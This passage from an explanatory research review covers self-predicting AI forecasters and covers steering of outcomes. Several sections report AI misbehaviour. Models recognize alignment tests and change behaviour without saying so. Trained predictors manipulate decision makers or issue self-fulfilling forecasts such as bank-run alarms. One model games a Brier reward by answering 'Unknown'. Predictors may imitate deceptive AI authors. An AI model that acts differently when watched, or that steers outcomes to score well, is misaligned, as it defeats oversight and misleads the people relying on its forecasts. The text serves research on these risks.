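Even with unlimited time, a predictor can't make a correct definite prediction if something reads the prediction and does the opposite. For example, a program might look up a prediction of whether it will output 0 or 1, then output the other number. Predicting a probability instead doesn't by itself solve the problem. A program could output 1 when the announced probability of a 1 is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Its reaction function then jumps over the diagonal at 1/2, as the intensive care unit's does at 0.7, so no announced probability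 is correct.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, researchers introduced a way around this obstacle called a reflective oracle. It is an idealized device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?", where the program may itself call the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly q, its answer may be random, with whatever odds keep the oracle's answers consistent with the behavior of the programs that call it.

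Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle on whether x, the program's own probability of outputting 1, is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if the oracle returns no. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would always return yes and the program would always output 0, making x equal to 0. If x were below 1/2, the oracle would always return no, making x equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the only consistent forecast is x = 1/2, which requires the oracle to return yes half the time.

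In the pencil drawing, random answers fill the jump with a vertical line, which the pencil can follow across the diagonal. Random answers also work for the intensive care unit if the unit asks the oracle whether a patient's risk is above 70 percent and gives extra care whenever the answer is yes. The oracle has to answer yes with probability 2/7, because 5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.7. These are the same proportions as in the example for Perdomo's method, but now 0.7 is correct for each patient before the oracle answers. The drawback is that a lottery decides who gets extra care.

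The solution works only because the program receives a yes or a no rather than the probability behind it, which real audiences usually see. If the program could read the figure 1/2 and apply a fixed rule to it, it could make the forecast wrong again.

Reflective oracles don't remove the choice among self-consistent answers either. For a program that asks the same question but outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no, forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. Different reflective oracles would give different ones, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them.

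### Predicting oneself as part of the world

A complete self-model is also difficult in theory because a Bayesian predictor can learn the truth only if its prior gives the truth some probability, a condition called having a grain of truth. An ideal predictor that considers every computable world is not itself computable, so if it is part of the world, the real world is not among the possibilities it considers.

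*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for players in a game. It uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. Each player can then form beliefs about opponents who are forming beliefs about that player. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behavior.

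Their construction is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates that eventually converge on the right answer, but can't determine how close any estimate is. A forecast might be 0.31 after a million steps and 0.34 after a billion, then move to 0.9 much later. Wyeth and colleagues contrast this with functions that a program can approximate to a precision chosen in advance. The result shows that consistent self-prediction requires nothing beyond what ordinary computation can reach in the limit, but it doesn't provide a way to decide when to stop the program and rely on its estimate.

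In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions along with what they will observe. In the standard theory, an agent forecasts an environment and treats its own choices as separate. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their agents a grain of truth, meaning that the agents assign some probability to the true universe, even when the possibilities include every computable universe.

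An agent that predicts its own actions can use them as evidence about what similar systems will do. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, while one that expects its copy to choose as it does cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a prior favoring simple universes makes an agent expect some similarity of this kind, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. A related argument from evhub is that a network could save space by using one mechanism both to make predictions and to model itself.

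A forecaster answers a different question depending on whether it treats its own answer as evidence or as an intervention. Suppose ten newspapers each use a copy of Alder, and one copy is about to announce a 0.95 risk that the bank will fail. If we treat that figure as evidence, we expect the other nine copies to announce something similar, so the predicted run is large. Under do(answer = 0.95), only one copy's announcement changes, so the predicted run is smaller. Both forecasts can be correct, but the second would mislead someone who wants to know what will happen when all ten copies answer.

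These agents have a very high degree of self-inclusion. Their own actions are a separate part of their input, so they don't have to work out which system in the world they are. They pursue outcomes because Meulemans and colleagues add a reward and a method of planning or learning how to obtain it, not because they predict themselves. The theory therefore shows that a predictor can coherently model itself, and how an agent could use such a model, but not that self-modeling creates goals.

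### Can language models predict their own answers?

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that today's AI agents loosely resemble the idealized agents they describe, because the underlying models also predict actions and observations together. Whether such models contain much information about themselves is an empirical question.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained on that behavior. For example, the researchers asked a model to suppose that it had received a certain prompt, such as a sentence to complete, and to say what the second character of its response would be. They then gave it the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared the response with the prediction. Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number or would favor the more wealth-seeking option. The model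 could not write out any reasoning before it answered.

At first, the models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as always guessing the most common response would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of prompts absent from the examples. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

That improvement could have come from learning patterns in the examples, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. The gap did not seem to come from a shortage of examples, since GPT-4o's accuracy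 at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 training examples.

They also tested whether a model's self-predictions would change when its behavior did. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any further questions about itself. After its behavior changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have been more likely to describe its old behavior.

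Binder and colleagues call this introspection, meaning access to facts about oneself that training data don't supply. They suggest that the model works out internally what it would say, then uses that answer to determine the property it was asked about. This would avoid the infinite regress because the model simulates its answer to a simpler question than the one it is answering.

This is good evidence that models have some information about their own behavior that other models lack, but it doesn't establish self-location. As with Alder's routine for banks, a model could reuse its routine for completing sentences without identifying itself as the system that would write them. The wording of the question proves little, because Binder and colleagues trained the second model, GPT-4o, on questions about what "you" would answer even when the correct response was Llama's. The experiments also didn't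 require a model to know how its answers affect anyone, so they provide no evidence of the causal self-knowledge that the bank question requires.

Prediction and later training both seem to have contributed. The models needed fine-tuning before they could answer these questions well, but the comparison with the second model suggests that they also used information that wasn't in the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning may have taught them to use a capacity they already had. Because all the models had already been trained as assistants, the experiments can't show whether learning to predict text was enough to produce that capacity.

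The ability was also narrow. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points. The models did no better than guessing the most common response when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the main character's name in a story. When asked whether Llama would change its answer if someone questioned it, GPT-4o was right 76.5 percent of the time and Llama 74.5 percent. Learning to predict their own short answers did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves or consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

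The failures on long responses matter for forecasting because an AI forecaster may reason at length before it settles on a probability. If a model predicts itself by internal simulation, it may be unable to fit that much reasoning into a single unwritten step. More recent models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. This might also let models simulate more of their own answers, although solving a problem silently is a different task from predicting one's own answer to it.

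### Recognizing a test

Self-location includes knowing both which system one is and what situation one is in. A model that represents its current conversation as a safety test has a belief about the computation it is performing now, not just general knowledge about AI systems and how people test them.

AI models now often consider that they might be being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is strong evidence that the model can form beliefs about its current situation.

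The figure is weaker evidence that the model can tell a test from real use, because it covers only tests, and a model that suspected a test everywhere would also score highly. Suppose half of a model's conversations were tests, and it raised the possibility of a test in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks. Its suspicion would be correct only about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. If it raised the possibility in only 5 percent of real tasks, its suspicion would be correct about 95 percent of the time. The rate during real use therefore matters as much as the rate in tests.

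*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own, stricter measurement. In an automated audit, investigators examined readouts of the model's internal activity for each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts connected awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent.

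The 43 and 96 percent figures measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test without letting this affect a choice, and Anthropic and AISI used different tests. cheema also argues that Anthropic's figure is hard to interpret because the wording is confusing and the results are incomplete, and that the company says little about how much awareness changed the model's behavior or in which direction.

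Looking inside the model matters because what it writes may not reveal that it suspects a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes internal evidence that an earlier Mythos model recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without mentioning either in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, saw so much awareness of testing in an earlier model, Opus 4.6, that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

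None of this shows that prediction alone leads to self-location. After these models learned to predict text, developers trained them as assistants, and that training could affect both what they detect and what they report. For instance, Anthropic tells Claude in its published guidelines that it's "fine and good to flag" a suspected test, which could make Claude do so more often.

Text prediction could still teach a model much of what it needs to recognize that it is being tested. People write test scenarios differently from ordinary requests, so a model will predict the transcript of a safety test better if it recognizes what kind of document it is reading. At that stage, the model can represent the document as a transcript of an AI being tested without representing itself as that AI. Training it to speak as the AI in the transcript could lead it to represent itself as the one being tested.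 Comparing how often a model does this before and after its assistant training would help separate the effect of that training from the effect of text prediction.

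## Does training reward a predictor for using its self-model?

A language model that can recognize a test might also recognize that depositors will read its forecast about their bank. Whether it would use that knowledge to choose which outcome its forecast helps bring about depends partly on whether its answers during training could affect the outcomes it was trained to predict.

In fixed-record training, the events are over before the predictor answers, as when a weather model learns from past decades of data. In outcome-coupled training, the predictor answers first, people may react, and developers then adjust the predictor based on what happened. Only outcome-coupled training can reward a predictor for changing an outcome, and whether it does depends on the training algorithm.

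### What the gradient includes

Suppose an archive covers many ballot measures like the earlier one. None had a published forecast, and 25 percent passed. The predictor's answers in training cannot change that figure, so it gets the lowest average Brier loss by answering 0.25. Knowing how voters react to forecasts would not improve its score.

Now suppose the predictor publishes its forecast p before each vote, so that the measure passes with probability g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the measure passes and 0 if it fails. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss would change if p changed slightly. The software finds this by working backwards through the arithmetic that produced the loss, and the voters are not part of that arithmetic. It therefore treats y as a constant and gets 2(p − y), which averages

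2(p − g(p)).

The true rate of change has a further term, g′(p)(1 − 2p), for the forecast's effect on the voters. That term makes a false forecast of 0 score best. Without it, training settles at the self-consistent answer, 1/3. At 1/3, the gradient is 2/3 when the measure fails, which happens two times in three, and −4/3 when it passes, so the average is zero.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) calls this break in the calculation a stop-gradient. The paper argues that, under suitable conditions, a stop-gradient makes ordinary gradient descent on live outcomes behave like the learning procedures Oesterheld and colleagues describe, which settle on self-consistent answers. So blocking the gradient removes the reward for making events easier to predict, but a predictor trained this way could still settle on 0.95 for the bank.

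Other algorithms don't prevent this effect. A policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the predictor try several answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It uses only the scores, which reflect everything that affected them, including the voters. If the predictor publishes 0.3 before some votes and 0.4 before others, its average loss is 0.218 with 0.3 and 0.232 with 0.4. Training therefore favors 0.3 over 0.4, then something lower, and eventually 0.

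### How developers train AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasters now often use policy gradients, which can reward a model for steering outcomes. The main safeguard is that they train on questions whose outcomes are already fixed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, each with news articles published before the prediction date. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. Mantic did the background research in advance and stored it in the prompts. The model's knowledge ended before the questions began, so it had to forecast events whose outcomes Mantic already knew.

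Developers train predictors on past events mainly to get feedback sooner. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated their questions from news reports, and their blog post *OpenForecaster* explains that waiting for future events would delay feedback by at least weeks.

These developers work hard to keep information about the outcome from reaching the predictor. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search the web. They filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its reward favors honest forecasts if no such information leaks. On a live question, that guarantee would also require that the forecast not affect the event.

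*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained agents on live questions. Each evening, the system selects 500 questions that should resolve the next day. An agent searches the web and gives a probability for each one, and about a day later the system looks up the results and updates the model. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

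Formally, this is outcome-coupled training, but the forecasts could hardly have changed the outcomes. The system stores each forecast until the result arrives, and one sample question is whether the day's high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. If people could see the forecasts and react to them, the same setup might reward steering the outcomes.

The algorithm would weaken that reward by comparing attempts that share one outcome. The agent makes four attempts at each question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent makes two attempts at the ballot question, 0.1 and 0.5, and voters see the average, 0.3. The measure then has a 32 percent chance of passing, so 0.5 has the lower expected loss, at 0.250 against 0.266. If the agent had instead published each attempt before a separate vote, 0.1 would have had the lower expected loss, at 0.202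 against 0.250, because it would have discouraged supporters. With a shared outcome, an attempt that makes the event more predictable also helps the other attempts. But training can still favor a self-fulfilling forecast. If depositors saw 0.95 and started a run, 0.95 would also be the best attempt in its group.

Some developers grade forecasters against written rubrics and don't reward outcomes at all. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes such work and calls outcome rewards delayed and noisy, since a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. A grade given before the event can't reward a forecaster for causing it, unless developers choose the rubric by how accurate the resulting forecasts turn out to be.

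### Learning to search over answers

Hudson describes four ways a predictor could come to choose its forecasts for their effects, even if no gradient runs through those effects. It could learn to search over answers, be selected by something other than gradients, carry habits from historical data into a setting where it has influence, or be trained without gradients.

Learned search is the most direct way training could reward a predictor for using its self-model. Suppose an agent forecasts every week whether the same bank will fail and is rewarded for its total score, as *AlphaBet*'s agents are. It could find that an alarming forecast in the first week would start a bank run and make the remaining weeks easy to predict. *AlphaBet* trains on resolved questions, where forecasts can't change the outcome, so this kind of search wouldn't raise the agent's score there, but it could on live questions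 about banks.

In experiments, Hudson deliberately rewarded a predictor for its influence during training. A simulated decision maker chose among eight actions using the predictor's predictions about each one, and the gradient ran through the predictions' effect on that choice. The predictor learned to push the decision maker towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy on the chosen actions rose more than any other model's, but its accuracy across all eight soon fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training.

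Hudson then cut the gradient through the decision for a model that had already learned to manipulate, which is like switching to historical data. The manipulation decreased, but the drop was smaller and slower than under one version of a joint scoring method that makes predictors compete. So training on historical data may be slow to remove a habit learned elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that a model would develop the search unprompted, since Hudson built the reward for influence into the training.

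### Selection without a gradient

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiment on selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learners that could do better by changing the data they would later receive. They called an incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaved as though it were absent, and they looked for changes in training that would make the learner act on it.

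In their first test, a predictor forecasts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best forecast is zero for each. But if its forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other is not random on the next step. This false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make it, because each update depended only on the current error.

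Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the loss. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations and frequent replacement, predictors often learned to make the false forecast.

The predictor in this test has only two adjustable numbers and no model of the world or itself, yet selection made it sacrifice accuracy to make the future easier to predict. So a predictor can steer without modeling itself. A self-model could still make steering much more flexible, because a predictor that understood its own influence could find new ways to use it without further selection.

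The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The learner's algorithm counts only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Learners almost always defected without population-based training, but often cooperated when it was used.

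This happened even when Krueger and colleagues compared the learners after every round, which should have left no time for cooperation to raise their scores. Their explanation is that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which tends to raise its current score, so selection favors it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones, and people who liked what they saw used the service more. The researchers used population-based training to select recommenders only for how accurately they predicted clicks. Across 20 trials, this selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate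 recommenders, selection increased the change in users only when accuracy was above 60 percent, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive. The simulation was crude and guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so the experiment tested only whether selection would increase that change.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to the next learner to arrive. Attempts in *FutureWorld* share an outcome in a similar way. The method worked well in the two simple tests, although some learners in small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users. They think the copies became too different from one another for the method to suit that setting.

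Forecasting companies also select models without using gradients. Mantic, for example, looked for the best combination of five forecasts from different models. The best one had two from Mantic's own trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic scored the forecasts on past questions, so none of the models could gain from influencing events.

The result could be different if a company compared forecasters after publishing their answers. Suppose it uses two forecasters in separate regions with equally fragile banks. One announces 0.4 and depositors stay calm, while the other announces 0.95 and causes runs. Their expected losses are 0.24 and 0.0475. After forecasts for ten banks in each region, the alarming forecaster would usually have a clearly better record, giving the company good commercial reasons to keep it. Consequence-invariant training rules out this comparison,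 but an ordinary company might consider it sensible quality control.

### From past events to a live audience

Training on a fixed record doesn't reward steering, but it doesn't penalize a disposition to steer either. Suppose one predictor infers its answers and another searches for the best-scoring answer. On the archive of ballot measures, both answer 0.25 and receive the same score. However large the archive is, their answers give training no basis for favoring either one. When voters start reading the forecasts, the first can announce 1/3 while the second announces 0. Hudson describes this pathway with a model that learned only from history and is then deployed where it knows it can influence the outcome.

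A capable model could work out from general knowledge about bank runs that an announced forecast of 0.95 would come true, even without past examples of self-fulfilling forecasts. Excluding its own answers from its training data therefore doesn't prevent it from working this out.

The usual reply is that knowing about an option doesn't give a model a motive to take it. This seems right, since someone can understand bank runs without wanting to start one. But training on scores might still give a model a general motive to score well. If it did, knowing about its influence would be enough for the model to start steering outcomes, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

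*OpenForecaster* describes a small example of a model protecting its score in an unintended way. The model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. When its developers rewarded only a version of the Brier score, the trained model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in 40 percent of samples. They think this reward gave the model little incentive to explore answers to hard questions, and they fixed the problem by also rewarding correct answers.

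This shows that forecasters can learn strategies that improve their score more than they help the user. It is weak evidence of a general motive to score well, because training had directly reinforced answers like "Unknown". To steer its first live audience, a model would have to seek a better score by a method that training had never rewarded. It would also need the extra steps that John_Maxwell thought a plain predictor would lack, although these may be small for a model that already understands how developers train and grade it.

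Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether AI forecasters steer in this way. In August 2026, Xu, Tang and colleagues reviewed the field in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and found that existing evaluations don't yet establish that published AI forecasts influence outcomes at all. They suggest that benchmarks linked to live markets could test for this influence.

The closest studies don't measure whether training rewards a predictor for using its self-model. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro progressively more information about the theory that market forecasts feed back into prices. The models then forecast anonymized data from the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. The effect on accuracy depended on the model and on how much context it had. Because the data were historical, the models' forecasts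 could not influence the markets.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that AI had influenced human forecasters. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecasts then moved towards those that AI models gave in 2025. They did, but this could be because both the crowd and the models got closer to the truth. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant effect of AI (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and may be less likely than other people to defer to AI. Even a clear effect would have shown only that AI influenced the forecasters, not that it steered them.

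Researchers could test for steering directly by training a forecaster on resolved questions and then asking it about simulated elections, telling it in half of them that voters will see its answer. If the forecaster knows how voters would react to each possible answer, and only one answer would still be accurate after they saw it, then a consistent shift away from that answer towards the best-scoring one would be evidence of steering.

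### Training without gradients

Krueger and colleagues also tested a training method that doesn't compute gradients, a simple form of Q-learning. It keeps a running average of the reward that follows each possible move and usually picks the move with the highest average. The learner again played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and was set to value only the current round. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time.

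The learner did not plan ahead. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which earned 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which earned −1/2. Its averages therefore made cooperation look about as good as defection. The failure occurred only under particular starting conditions, and the learner always defected otherwise. Moving learners between copies of the game also prevented the failure.

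A forecaster with a memory could make the same mistake without any change to its weights and without ever considering its own influence. Suppose its notes show that high forecasts about fragile banks have scored better than low ones. If it therefore makes more high forecasts, it will cause more runs.

Xu and colleagues describe forecasting systems that adapt through an external memory rather than retraining, so this kind of learning is possible in practice. It is less clear how well language models can do it. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models analyze their own forecasting records and rewrite their prompts accordingly, but their forecasts didn't improve. A model that can't learn to forecast better from its record may also be slow to learn steering from it, although newer models could be better at both.

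### Feedback between generations of models

Over time, even fixed-record training can become outcome-coupled. A new model can't change the events in its archive, but earlier models may have influenced them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a model's predictions alter its environment and so change the data that later versions learn from. Mantic's training questions, for example, ran until December 2025, by which time its earlier systems had competed in public forecasting tournaments. Any effect on those events was probably tiny, but such effects could grow as more people act on AI forecasts.

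Human forecasts have influenced their own outcomes over decades. Moore's law began as an observation about the progress of computer chips and became an industry plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. A model trained on the history of the chip industry learns from a record that the forecast helped to create.

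Repeated retraining doesn't by itself favor the best-scoring answers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes retraining as two alternating steps, in which developers fit a model to the data and its deployment then changes the data. For the ballot measure, successive models' forecasts would approach 1/3. For the bank, successive forecasts would stay near their starting value, whether they began near 0.4 or near 0.95, because the outcomes would match them.

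Selection between the two lines would favor the bank runs, because developers or customers who keep the forecasters with the best records will tend to choose the line that announces 0.95. Scoring every forecaster on the same events, as tournaments do, doesn't always prevent this. If one forecaster has a large enough audience to start a run by announcing 0.95, a rival that announced 0.4 for the same bank will have an expected loss of 0.35 instead of 0.24, so the influential forecaster looks better partly because it made its rival's forecast less accurate.

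It is hard to say how strong this feedback is. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines whether prediction markets affect politics, and its clearest recent case is the market on Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Donors and journalists were reacting to polls and a debate at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the market's prices, and the paper treats the size of that effect as an open question. The same problem would arise in measuring how much an AI forecaster's own influence contributed to its record.

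General-purpose models can have a similar effect on their users. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a deployed language model influences the messages it later receives, because people change how they write to it. Some AI companies test a new model by replaying conversations that people had with an earlier one. The new model can't change what those people wrote, so the test doesn't reward it for influencing users. But the users had already adapted to the earlier model, so a new model that suits their changed habits will tend to do better.

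Developers could avoid rewarding influence by comparing forecasters only on events that no forecast could have affected. But they would learn the least about how well a system forecasts human affairs from the safest events, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas.

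## Can a predictor take on goals by predicting other AI systems?

Steering can arise when training rewards or selects a predictor for its influence. But a predictor could also give goal-directed answers without that training, because some of the things it has to predict have goals. Unlike a weather model trained only on measurements, a forecaster of human affairs has to predict what AI systems will write and do, and some of those systems may have their own goals.

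Whether those aims influence the reader depends on the form of Alder's answer. Suppose a foundation will use an AI adviser in 2028, and the adviser will favor projects that buy its maker's products. If asked how likely the adviser is to recommend a certain project, Alder can answer 0.8, which is a fact about the adviser. If asked to write the recommendation, Alder produces a sample, meaning one of the texts it considers likely. An accurate sample will also favor the maker's products, and a reader who takes it for Alder's own advice will serve the adviser's aims. Alder hasn't chosen anything for its consequences, just as the predictor in Bunthut's example had no preference for paperclips.

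Bengio's design avoids this by returning only probabilities. But many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is also a sample of text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can trust such reasoning only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

### Who would have written this?

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the text that some process, such as scraping the internet, would collect. The model uses a prompt as evidence to infer what sort of world and author would have produced the text so far, and continues it accordingly. They consider prompting such a model the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models, provided the model infers a human author.

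That condition can fail even on a simple task. Researchers asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, to continue an article called "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland piece. When they added the words "This article was written by", it named "an AI writer" as the author. When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, it named "Sophia". The model may have recognized its own prose as machine-written. But its fine-tuning may also have biased it towards calling itself an AI, or it may have learned that bylines at the end of an article usually belong to AI writers.

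A language model writes in small pieces and takes each piece as input before producing the next. If it identifies the text as its own, any continuation it predicts is correct, because its prediction becomes the text. This is the case g(p) = p again, in which accuracy does not constrain the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this problem anyway, since such a model would be useless for almost any task.

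They worry more about other AI authors, for two reasons. As AI systems write more of the internet, any given text is more likely to come from one. As AI systems improve, excellent work also becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was evidence of exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer.

Bayes' rule shows how these two effects combine. As an invented example, suppose AI systems write 1 percent of research papers. One AI paper in 100 solves a major open problem, compared with one human paper in 10,000. If the prompt describes a paper that solves such a problem, the probability that an AI wrote it is

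(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.50.

So asking for outstanding work raises the probability of an AI author from 1 percent to 50 percent. If AI systems wrote 10 percent of papers, the same request would raise the probability from 10 percent to 92 percent.

Suppose that one in 100 of these AI authors writes to advance a hidden aim and the rest are harmless. Given the 92 percent figure, each sample then has about a 0.9 percent chance of imitating an author with a hidden aim. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 samples does so is about 60 percent.

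The most worrying case in the paper is a prompt for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, dated one year in the future. People are very unlikely to find a solution that quickly, so the model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that published a false one to manipulate anyone who asked a predictor for a solution. This can happen even if the training data contain no such AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing.

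The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent for its output to be untrustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's work, even though it would reflect only human ability. The comparison is a convincing reason not to trust the predictor's text, but how much damage the text could do still depends on the predictor's abilities.

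If this is right, the method helps least when people need it most, because predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AI systems are unlikely to exist in it but dangerous if they are likely to.

### Keeping AI authors out of the answer

One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely. The prompt could refer to the near future, or to a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war in which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work.

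But a prompt can supply only observations, and a powerful AI could have faked them. Let m be the probability the predictor gives to a malign superintelligence that already exists and would fake whatever the prompt describes. Let q be the probability of the same observations if there is no such AI. After reading the prompt, the predictor gives the malign explanation a probability of

m / (m + (1 − m)q).

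Suppose m is 0.001. If the prompt describes events with a 10 percent chance of happening, the malign explanation has a probability of about 1 percent. If the events have a one-in-a-million chance, that probability rises to 99.9 percent. So a very unlikely story about a world without AI can raise the probability the predictor assigns to an AI having produced it.

This calculation relies on the strong assumption that the malign AI would be certain to fake those particular events. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that less likely prompts become safe if this assumption is false. If the AI had only a one-in-1,000 chance of faking the events, the two explanations would be equally likely when q was about one in a million, rather than one in 1,000.

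Several other remedies are meant to lower m or change what the model predicts. Developers could train only on old records, from when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but they would lose all the recent data. They could remove AI-written text so that the model learned never to predict any. But a few missed documents could prevent the model from learning this, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write text that served its goals. Developers could also state in the prompt that every laboratory had adopted a safe way of building AI, but they would need a good idea of what that way was.

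Formal proofs look more promising because a computer can check them, but Hubinger and colleagues think they cover too little of what people want from a predictor. Dividing a project into many short tasks keeps each prompt plausible, as long as nobody feeds the results of one task into the next. Otherwise, a prompt could contain a year's research that appeared overnight, which is itself suspicious. The tasks also require many samples, which raises the chance that at least one imitates a malign author, as the example above showed. This risk doesn't grow with the number of samples if the predictor already knows which kind of AI exists, because then the samples are either all safe or all unsafe.

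The last remedy is to limit how much users ask for. They can make their prompts gradually more ambitious and stop when the answers stop improving, since going further adds risk without adding quality. Even with careful prompts, Hubinger and colleagues expect the approach to fail on tasks that no conceivable group of people could do. In 2023 they hoped that work within this limit would be enough to help align the next, stronger generation of models. That hope is harder to sustain when AI systems already do work that people had failed to do, because a request for equally good work is then evidence that the author is an AI.

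### A predictor unsure where its data come from

The system with aims has so far been part of the world that the predictor describes, but it could also be the source of the predictor's data. Vanessa Kosoy raised this possibility in the comment on John_Maxwell's post that gave the example of outcomes A and B. She credited the idea to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A powerful predictor may consider the hypothesis that some agent is simulating its whole world. Under that hypothesis, the agent controls what the predictor will observe next, so to predict well, the predictor must work out what the agent wants.

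The bank shows how this could affect a forecast. Suppose a predictor gives an invented 20 percent weight to the hypothesis that a simulator will make the bank fail. Otherwise it puts the risk at 0.4, because it overlooks the effect of its own announcement. It reports

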